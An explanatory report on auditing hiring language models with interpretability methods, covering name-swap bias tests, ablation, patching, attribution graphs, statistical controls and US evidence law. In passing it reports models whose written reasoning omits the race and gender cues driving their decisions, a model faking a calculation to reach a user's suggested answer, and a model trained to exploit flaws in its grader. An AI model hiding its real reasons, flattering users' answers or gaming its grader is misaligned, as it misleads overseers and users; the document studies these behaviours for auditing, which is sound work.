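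Karvonen and Marks found that, with a short, simple prompt, four open models recommended Black and White applicants, and men and women, at rates that differed by about 2 percentage points or less. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, its office locations and the description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B now recommended Black applicants 11 points more often than White ones. Three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but a gap came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

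None of this appeared in the models' written reasoning. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and it never mentioned either in its reasoning. Given the same CV under two names, it recommended "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker". It mentioned the applicant's military background and the CV's poor formatting in both replies, but treated them as grounds for rejection only in Baker's case.

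With results like these, an auditor could report that changing the name on these CVs changes how often the model recommends an interview. This is a causal claim, because only the name differed. The results don't establish that the model responds to race, since names can also suggest other things, such as social class. The finding also depends heavily on the prompt, and an auditor who had used only the short prompt would have found almost nothing.

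### Probing for race

A probe trained on the activations for these CVs would very likely predict race well, because the name is in the text and models learn from their training data which names are more common in which racial groups. The auditor could then write that the activations contain information about the applicant's race. But the probe would probably be just as accurate with the short prompt, where the gap was small, as with the longer one, where it reached 11 points. She couldn't use the probe's accuracy to determine which prompt leads the model to treat people differently.

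### Removing race from the activations

To test whether a model needs a component for some behaviour, researchers remove the component and see what changes, which they call ablation. The simplest version sets an activation to zero, as when setting B to zero raised the loan applicant's score from 2 to 4. But if the activation is rarely zero, the output may change only because the network is in an unusual state. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several alternatives. Mean ablation substitutes the average over many inputs, and resample ablation substitutes the value from another input. If B averages 0.5 across all applicants, mean ablation gives this applicant a score of 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 3 rather than 4, so an auditor has to report which version she used.

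Language models rarely have a single unit for race. They often represent a concept as a direction, which is a particular pattern across thousands of units. Karvonen and Marks removed the direction for race with a refined form of ablation:

1. They ran each model on a separate set of AI-written scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, in versions that differed in the person's race. In every layer, they averaged the activations for each group.
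2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, and divided each unit's difference by the amount that unit normally varies. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is the direction *u*.
3. They calculated the position of each group's average along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model read the real CVs, they moved its activations to the midpoint along *u*, for every token in every layer, and left everything else as it was.

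If *v* is the list of activations for one token in one layer, and *p* is its position along *u*, the edit is

new *v* = *v* − (*p* − *b*) × *u*.

Suppose the average position along *u* is −1 for White applicants and 3 for Black applicants, so that *b* is 1. The edit then moves an activation at 2.6 and one at −0.7 to the same position, 1, so position along *u* no longer distinguishes the two groups. Karvonen and Marks edited a direction for gender in the same way.

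The edit reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. A cruder edit that set the position to zero worked for two of the models in early trials, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. An auditor has to check for this kind of damage, because a model that rejects everyone would also show no gap between the two groups.

Karvonen and Marks therefore measured what else the edit changed. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. With the short prompt, the share of applicants that each model recommended changed by at most 1.8 points.

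The share changed more with a realistic prompt, falling from 39.7% to 32.9% for Mistral Small and rising from 53.5% to 67.0% for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. The largest gaps in their main results are about 12 points. Even if race and gender each produced a gap that large, raising every applicant to the rate of the most favoured group would lift the average by only about 12 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient in general.

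Another experiment tested whether the direction represents race or just certain names. Karvonen and Marks added a line about membership of a college's alumni network to CVs without names. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and in the same two cities. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this gap too, although the scenarios used to derive the direction did not involve colleges. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but there is no obvious reason why a direction derived from people's names would carry information about that.

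| Step | What the auditor could write | What she couldn't yet write |
|---|---|---|
| Changing names | With this prompt, the model recommends more interviews when the same CV has a name associated with Black applicants | The model responds to race and not to something else about the names |
| Probing for race | The model's activations contain information about the applicant's race | The model uses that information |
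| Removing the direction | Most of the gap depends on this direction, whether a name or a college suggests the applicant's race | The edited model is fair to other groups or with other prompts |

For a rule about unequal outcomes, the name test may be all the auditor needs. Removing the direction is more useful when an employer deletes names from CVs and says that race therefore can't matter. The published formula edits race and gender together, so an auditor reporting on race alone should repeat the test with only the race direction edited. Editing also requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models, though they could still change the names they sent to GPT-4o.

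### Activation patching

Ablation tests whether part of a model is necessary for a behaviour, and activation patching can test whether that part is sufficient to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe patching as overwriting some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input.

*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activations at one layer and one position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", those activations were enough to produce that answer in this context. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. In practice, researchers repeat this for many layers, positions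 and pairs of prompts.

They usually measure the effect with a score, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. They call the run that supplies the activations "clean" and the run that receives them "corrupted", and calculate

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. In the hiring case, the score could be how strongly the model prefers "Yes" to "No". Suppose a CV with a Black applicant's name scores 3.0 and the same CV with a White applicant's name scores −1.0. The auditor patches one layer's activations from the first run into the second, and the score rises to 2.0. The effect is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference.

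In the loan network, putting back B's earlier value restored two of the three points that the applicant lost when her debts rose, an effect of 2/3. Putting back A's earlier value instead restored one point, an effect of 1/3. The effects add up to 1 because the score is a weighted sum of A and B. In a large network, they may not add up to 1, since one component can change what another does.

The auditor's conclusions depend on what she patches. If she copies the activations at the applicant's name in the first layer, she has in effect changed the name again, so she'll get an effect close to 1 without learning anything about race. Copying only the position along the race direction would be more informative. If that restored 0.75 of the difference, she could write that information along this direction is enough to produce most of the difference for this CV.

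Large models have too many components to patch one by one, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects of patching, a method called attribution patching. Karvonen and Marks used it to look for warning signs in models that seemed unbiased when tested with simple prompts. Models in which features related to race or gender had larger estimated effects tended to show more bias later with realistic prompts. However, they tested few models, had many ways to run the analysis, and couldn't reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail. They treat the result as a lead for future research, and it isn't strong enough evidence for an auditor to clear a hiring model.

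### Steering

In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations and observes how its behaviour changes. An auditor could take a CV with no name or other sign of race, add a multiple of the race direction to the activations, and see whether the model becomes more likely to recommend an interview. If the recommendation rate rose steadily as she increased the multiple, she could report that this direction can influence the model's decisions.

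Steering is better for finding out what a direction does than for finding out how much it matters in ordinary use. Suppose real CVs lie between −1 and 3 along a direction that represents race, and the model's decisions change only when the auditor pushes the activations to 20. No real applicant's CV would produce that value, so the experiment wouldn't show that race affects the decision about any of them.

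### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An auditor may also want to check a description of how a model decides, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) provides a theory for doing so. The auditor writes the description as a small causal model, matches each of its variables to a place in the network, then makes changes at those places and checks whether the network responds as the small model predicts.

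Suppose an employer says that its system recommends applicants who have at least five years' experience and an engineering degree. The small model has two variables, experience and degree, and its answer is yes only if both are. The auditor takes two CVs:

- Priya has eight years' experience but no engineering degree, so the answer is no.
- Tom has an engineering degree but only one year's experience, so the answer is also no.

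She runs the network on Priya's CV, but replaces the activations that supposedly represent the degree with those from Tom's. The small model now has yes for both variables, so it predicts that the network will recommend an interview. The network rejected both original CVs, so if it recommends this combination, the result is hard to explain unless those activations do represent the degree.

Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. Many interchange interventions are activation patches, but here the auditor uses an explicit theory to predict each result. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that for large models researchers aim only for an approximate match, which they measure as the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect. If 870 of 1,000 swaps did, the interchange intervention accuracy would be 87%. An auditor should compare this figure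 with the score of a trivial theory, because if the system rejects nearly everyone, a theory that always predicts "no" will also score highly.

She can test for race the same way. The employer's description has no variable for race, so swapping the race information between two CVs should never change the decision. If it does, the description is wrong or incomplete.

Because race is probably spread across many units, she would need what *Causal Abstraction* calls a distributed interchange intervention. This rewrites the activations in different coordinates, one of which might correspond to race, then swaps that coordinate and converts the result back. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) used a related search method to find and erase information about race in two small models. The method removed about half the bias but generalised poorly to prompts with a different layout.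 So a direction that an auditor finds with one prompt may not be the one that matters in the employer's own system.

### Explaining a single output

A rejected applicant may want to know why the model rejected her in particular. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that researchers at Anthropic developed for questions about single outputs. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led from a prompt to one output token.

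The individual units of a language model are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a replacement model from parts that are easier to interpret. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers called MLPs, which process each token separately. The replacement model keeps the attention layers but swaps the MLPs for a cross-layer transcoder, a network of "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". Each feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.

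For layer ℓ, the transcoder's imitation of the MLP's output is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

where a(1) is the list of feature activations at the first layer and W(1→ℓ) holds the weights with which those features write to layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between this imitation and the real output. It also penalises having many features active at once, since an explanation with thousands of active features would be no easier to follow than the original units. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of them active for an average token.

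The largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the differences between the two models back in as "error nodes" and fix the attention patterns at the original's values. The output then matches the original's exactly, but these corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

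The graph connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of each connection is the source's activation multiplied by a weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Software removes the weaker ones, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the amount of behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group, so the final diagram also depends on their judgement.

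In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they present are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. If the method succeeded equally often in an audit, the auditor would be unable to explain most applicants' rejections.

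### How Anthropic checked the graphs

Because a graph describes the replacement model, researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by intervention. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

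Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the original model by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is similar to an interchange intervention and is strong evidence that Haiku represents the state as an intermediate step in this case.

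Another of their examples concerns a model's account of its own reasoning. A user asks Haiku for help with a problem that requires multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentions getting 4. Haiku writes out what looks like a calculation, but the graph shows it dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features for this division made answers starting with 8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. The researchers already had a good idea of what they would find, though, which an auditor often won't have.

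Researchers also studied a model that another group had trained to exploit flaws in the system that grades its answers. Its trained habits included adding an extra verse about the task after a poem and recommending chocolate as an ingredient for soup. A set of features related to the grading flaws was active in conversations with users, and suppressing these features lowered the probability of starting an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. But when the model recommended chocolate, most of the influence came through other features. An auditor who had studied only the poems might have concluded that one mechanism explained all the habits.

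In broader checks, Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same changes in the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

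Some of the checks are easier to pass than they look. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and picked the layer at which the change had the largest effect. Their method also holds activations fixed up to that layer, so some effects on earlier features are bound to agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

Even intervention experiments can be hard to interpret. Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku correctly answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed its features for numbers ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

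### What later work changed

The original graphs couldn't show why a model's attention goes to one part of the text and not another. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Haiku correctly answered B, but the graph showed little more than Haiku copying the letter from option B. It didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year. A graph of a hiring decision could likewise show information moving from the applicant's name to the answer without showing why the model attended to the name.

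A model sets how much one token attends to another by calculating a score from the activations at both. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits this score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. In a multiple-choice example, much of the attention depended on features that mark a correct answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and activating them on another option, and the model's answer changed in line with their explanation.

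They also looked at how Haiku comes to repeat "Sally" after a text has mentioned Aunt Sally. When they suppressed features for the names of aunts and uncles in about 3–10% of the model's attention heads, it predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change that many heads probably because others take over when some stop working. This compensation could also make a simple ablation miss an important component. The new method has drawbacks too. It uses a different kind of feature, and its account of the MLP layers may hold only for the prompt being studied.

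Outsiders can now make such graphs for open models. Anthropic released its tools in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes testing a software library on models with up to 14 billion weights. Transcoders have also become easier to train. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training one for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. A team at Fudan University has extended the replacement model to cover attention, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. These models are much smaller than the ones companies are likely to use for important decisions.

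Researchers have also begun to automate feature labelling. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by concept and compares the effect of changing a group with the effect of changing the same number of random features from the same layers. Without this comparison, an auditor can't tell whether suppressing the "race" features changed a decision because they represent race or because suppressing any few dozen features would have changed it.

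A more fundamental problem is that the transcoder can leave out steps in the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small artificial network whose workings were already known. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced multi-step calculations with sums of single steps. This is partly because training penalises active features. If Dallas leads to Texas and Texas to Austin, a transcoder can use one fewer feature by connecting Dallas directly to Austin, and its output will be just as accurate. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar in a graph where a series of features for Copenhagen and Denmark collapsed into one step.

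A direct connection in one of these graphs is therefore weaker evidence than a chain. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin could be a product of the transcoder's training, whereas the "Sacramento" experiment also supports the step through Texas. Similarly, if a graph of a hiring decision connected the applicant's name directly to "No", the auditor couldn't conclude that the model had made no judgement about the applicant's race or qualifications.

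## How strong the evidence for a causal claim should be

An auditor can correctly predict how an intervention will change a model's answer and still have the wrong explanation. Researchers have documented several ways this happens, and some have found plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An auditor therefore needs controls that would expose such mistakes before she reports a cause. How many she needs depends on the claim she wants to make and on whether it will be used to, for example, question the developer, impose a fine or bring a lawsuit.

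### A patch that creates what it seems to find

Researchers often patch a single direction in a model's activations, such as the one for race in a hiring model. If the answer changes, they may conclude that the model stores the information there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong in a network with one input and three hidden units:

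- Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output.
- Unit 2 is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it changed.
- Unit 3 copies the input and passes it on to the output.

The formula is

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3,

so the output always equals the input, and unit 3 does all the work.

Suppose a researcher saves the activations for an input of 5, then runs the network on an input of 1 and patches the direction that gives units 1 and 2 equal weight. The two units sum to 5 in the saved run and 1 in the new run, so the patch adds 2 to each unit to make the sums match. Raising unit 1 from 1 to 3 does nothing, but raising unit 2 from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the output, which goes from 1 to 5. Because the network now behaves as if its input were 5, the researcher might conclude that units 1 and 2 carry the input to the output. But if she copied the saved values of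 both units, which are 5 and 0, the output would stay at 1. Her patch changed the output only because it used information from unit 1, which the output ignores, to activate unit 2, which no real input activates.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model adds "Mary". Earlier research had found that certain attention heads pass the position of the repeated name to later heads, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues still searched that MLP automatically for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

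The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
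| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, after a similar removal | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole of layer 8 didn't produce the direction's effect, and most of that effect disappeared without the part of the direction that later layers can't read. An auditor therefore couldn't conclude from the 46.7% alone that layer 8 stores the position of the names. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues recommend this comparison, along with measuring whether real inputs vary along the part that remains. They also found the same problem in experiments on editing facts, so a successful edit to a layer doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

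Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the search method, which some of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations normally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction can also contain an unreadable part. Unit 3 in the toy network is genuine, but when they removed the unreadable part of its direction and patched the rest, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, which would make the unit look like an illusion.

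The result in this example depends on whether the researcher rescales the part of the direction that remains, which is shorter than the original. If the researcher stretches it back to a length of 1 before patching, the output is 5 again. Unit 3 then passes the test, but so does the misleading combination of units 1 and 2, because only one direction in this network is readable. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate genuine from misleading directions in so small a network.

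Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2% of answers too few to count as a finding, since similar searches in their own work reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. The two groups disagree about what to call the result in layer 8, but neither gives an auditor grounds to report that the layer stores the position of the names.

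### Several explanations that fit equally well

Two or more competing explanations can also pass every test an auditor runs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They looked for circuits (parts of a network that can produce a behaviour without the rest) and for algorithms that matched the network under interchange interventions.

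Neither search gave a unique answer. One found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The other found several algorithms that matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. This would rule out some competing explanations, but their results give no reason to expect that it would always leave only one.

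A lending model can illustrate a minimal case from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Suppose units P and Q both switch on for applicants under 25, and the model refuses an applicant if either unit is on. If an auditor switches off only P, Q still triggers the refusal, so P seems not to matter. The same happens if she switches off only Q. If she instead looks for a part of the network that is enough to reproduce the model's decisions, either unit alone qualifies. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help her choose between them, because the two are equally simple.

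The auditor can distinguish between these explanations with another intervention. She switches on P for an applicant aged 40, and the model refuses him. The explanation that includes only Q predicts approval, so it is wrong. Switching on Q rules out the explanation that includes only P, which leaves the one that includes both. In a large network, the auditor may not know which interventions would separate the competing explanations. *The Dead Salmons* recommends that she then report all the explanations that fit, instead of picking one.

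The problem is worse if the auditor can choose freely how to match a network to an algorithm. Suppose an employer says that its system requires five years' experience and an engineering degree. To test this, the auditor needs a mapping between the network's activations and the variables "experience" and "degree". If the mapping can be any formula, however complicated, it can do the calculations she is looking for in the network. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that with unrestricted mappings almost any network can match any algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes their result as a proof that existing methods of causal abstraction can, in general, explain random networks.

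The remedy is to restrict the mapping, for example to simple directions, and to tell readers that this restriction is an assumption. An interchange intervention accuracy of 87% is much stronger evidence if the auditor chose the type of mapping beforehand than if she tried increasingly flexible ones until the score was high.

A model's behavior on different examples of a task may also have different explanations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on variants of the same task can overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples. It proposes grouping examples that the model seems to process similarly, then finding a circuit for each group. The groups are hypotheses, which researchers then test. In a hiring audit, the model might process CVs with a university degree differently from those without, and a circuit averaged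 over all the CVs could fail to describe how the model processes either group.

### Findings in networks that learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance.

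Probes, feature searches, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes some of these findings, but others remain because they have a real source other than training. Even random weights turn different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn that the numbers for "awful" go with bad reviews, although the network itself was never trained.

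*The Dead Salmons* therefore compares each probe with 100 probes trained on randomised versions of the same network. It calculates the p-value as in the reordering test for a model's origin, but uses randomised networks instead of random reorderings. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05.

The comparison changed the results of three experiments:

- **Sentiment:** Probes on every layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the random networks.
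- **Parts of speech:** Probes for nouns, verbs and so on also beat guessing, but only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random ones.
- **Geography:** The small model Pythia-160M contained information about the latitude and longitude of places. Much of it was already in the numbers that represent each word at the start, before any layer had processed them. To isolate what the layers add, the random versions kept these numbers, and the trained model's last layers still did clearly better.

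A probe for race in a hiring model needs the same control. A random network given a CV also retains the applicant's name, so a probe that beats guessing is weak evidence of what the trained model has learned. Running dozens of randomised copies of a large model would take a lot of compute. An auditor can use less by resetting one block of layers, rotating the activations at random or shuffling the labels that the probe learns from. *The Dead Salmons* calls beating a random network a low bar. It also recommends that researchers give the uncertainty of each finding and state which other explanations they haven't ruled out.

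*The Dead Salmons* argues that better methods won't remove the need for a statistical framework, because many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. The paper accepts that exploratory work, which looks for ideas to test later, doesn't have to meet these demands. An audit finding has to meet them because people may act on it.

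*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents statistical tests of how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from the research literature. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, but circuits discovered in trained models met them only to varying degrees. Auditors can use the tests to report how well a circuit meets each criterion, which is more informative than reporting only that they found one.

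### A graded standard

An auditor could combine these tests into a six-grade scale. The table uses the example of a hiring model that recommends Black applicants 11 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same CVs, and in which the auditor has found a direction that seems to represent race. The figures in the example sentences are invented.

| Grade | What the auditor does | What the report may say |
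|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Trains a probe and tests it on new CVs | "The activations contain information about the race that an applicant's name suggests." |
| 2. Necessity | Removes the direction | "On these CVs, removing this direction reduced the gap from 11 points to 1." |
| 3. Sufficiency | Copies only the position along this direction from one CV to another | "Changing this direction alone changed the decision on 30 of 200 CVs." |
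| 4. Specificity | Repeats the edits with random directions, compares the patch with one of the whole layer, and checks for damage to other abilities | "None of 99 random directions had as large an effect, and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed." |
| 5. Stability | Repeats the tests with prompts, jobs and CVs that played no part in finding the direction | "The result held for all five jobs and three prompt layouts that we tried." |
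| 6. Rerun | Has another team repeat the work with its own code and data | "A second auditor independently confirmed that this direction affects the model's decisions in the uses tested." |

A finding usually has to pass the earlier tests to reach a later grade, but a component can fail the necessity test and still matter. In the lending model, P is sufficient for a refusal but not necessary, because Q can take its place. A large model may have many such backups. An auditor who still thinks a component matters after it fails this test should report the failure and explain why.

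By this standard, Karvonen and Marks's removal of the race direction in open models supports a claim of necessity. Their test with colleges instead of names adds some evidence of stability, and their checks on general knowledge partly test specificity. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" after researchers swapped Texas for California inside the model. This is good evidence of sufficiency, but only for a single prompt.

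Even the highest grade of evidence doesn't justify saying "this is where the model decides on race". *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes between a component's effect, which an intervention can measure, and the claim that a mechanism is located in that component. The effect has a definite value once the auditor has specified the model, the inputs and the change, but the location may not be unique. None of these results shows that the model ignores race once the direction is removed, since it may represent race elsewhere or use a proxy such as an applicant's postcode.

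### How many alarms are true

The grades concern the evidence for one finding. If an auditor tests many models, she also has to consider how rare the behaviour is. Suppose 1 model in 100 hides a dangerous behaviour, and a test catches 90% of those models but also gives a false alarm for 5% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 models:

- 100 hide the behaviour, and the test catches 90 of them.
- 9,900 don't, and the test gives false alarms for 495 of them.

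There are 585 alarms, of which 90 are true:

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15.

So only about 15% of the alarms are true, although the test sounds accurate. That percentage depends heavily on the base rate, the share of models that hide the behaviour. If 1 in 10 models hid it, about two thirds of the alarms would be true. An auditor rarely knows the base rate, so she should show how her conclusion changes under several assumptions about it.

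With a base rate of 1 in 100, the test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its alarms to be true. To show that the rate is that low, auditors would need thousands of harmless models, or at least comparable cases, which they may not have. It would be easier to add a second test. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones will remain. Roughly three quarters of the models that fail both tests will therefore be hiding the behaviour.

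Independent evidence is hard to get. Two probes trained on the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second may add little. After a probe raises an alarm, an intervention is better than a second probe because it tests something different. The rerun in grade 6 should also use new data to make it more independent of the first run.

A clean result is more reassuring in this example, because 10 of the 9,415 models that pass the first test hide the behaviour, or about 1 in 940. But this figure assumes the test catches 90% of such models, and a probe that detects one kind of lie may miss another.

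### What courts ask of an expert

An auditor may have to defend her methods in court. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that calls the expert must show that it is more likely than not that her testimony:

- will help the judge or jury to decide the case
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
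- applies those methods reliably to the facts of the case

A 2023 amendment put the "more likely than not" standard into the text of the rule (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Many courts had been admitting doubtful testimony and letting the jury decide how much weight it deserved. The amendment makes clear that the judge must first decide whether the testimony meets the standard.

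Much of Rule 702 comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The Court suggested that judges consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Judges can weigh these factors differently from case to case.

The graded standard would help with several of these requirements. Testing her method on random directions and random networks lets the auditor estimate how often it finds something that isn't there. Stability matters for the requirement of reliable application, because a method that worked on GPT-2 may fail on the model in the case. General acceptance is harder to show, because Makelov's and Wu's groups dispute whether a standard check can tell a real finding from an artefact. A lawyer could use that dispute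 to cross-examine either side's expert.

Evidence can be admitted without being strong enough to prove a claim. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters more or less probable, so an alarm that raises the probability of a hidden behaviour from 1% to 15% is relevant. But the claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the fact is more likely than not, and 15% is well below that threshold.

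Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert uses an AI tool to reach her opinion, but less clearly when someone presents a tool's output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who runs a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An employee who ran an auditor's probe and printed the score could raise the same problem.

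Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to such output. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the evidence rules committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft; the Department of Justice dissented because it thought Rule 702 was enough. Other critics said the draft could cover ordinary evidence such as location data, and that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants.

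In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule yet. It prepared a new draft that covers only artificial intelligence. The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It doesn't require anyone to examine a model's internals. Some commentators had argued that unbiased validation tests could show reliability without an expert.

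The rule's prospects have since worsened. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts who addressed the committee on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the results of ordinary software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. For now, an auditor's safest course is to testify as an expert and prepare to meet every requirement of Rule 702.

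### But-for causation in discrimination cases

Under the but-for test of causation in US discrimination law, a claimant has to show that the outcome would have been different if a protected characteristic, such as their race, had been different. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described this as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. The characteristic doesn't have to be the only cause.

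In Karvonen and Marks's test, only the name on each CV changed, and Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs. Each of those changes is close to but-for evidence, except that a name can also suggest social class. The model's randomness could also explain a changed decision, so the auditor should run each version several times.

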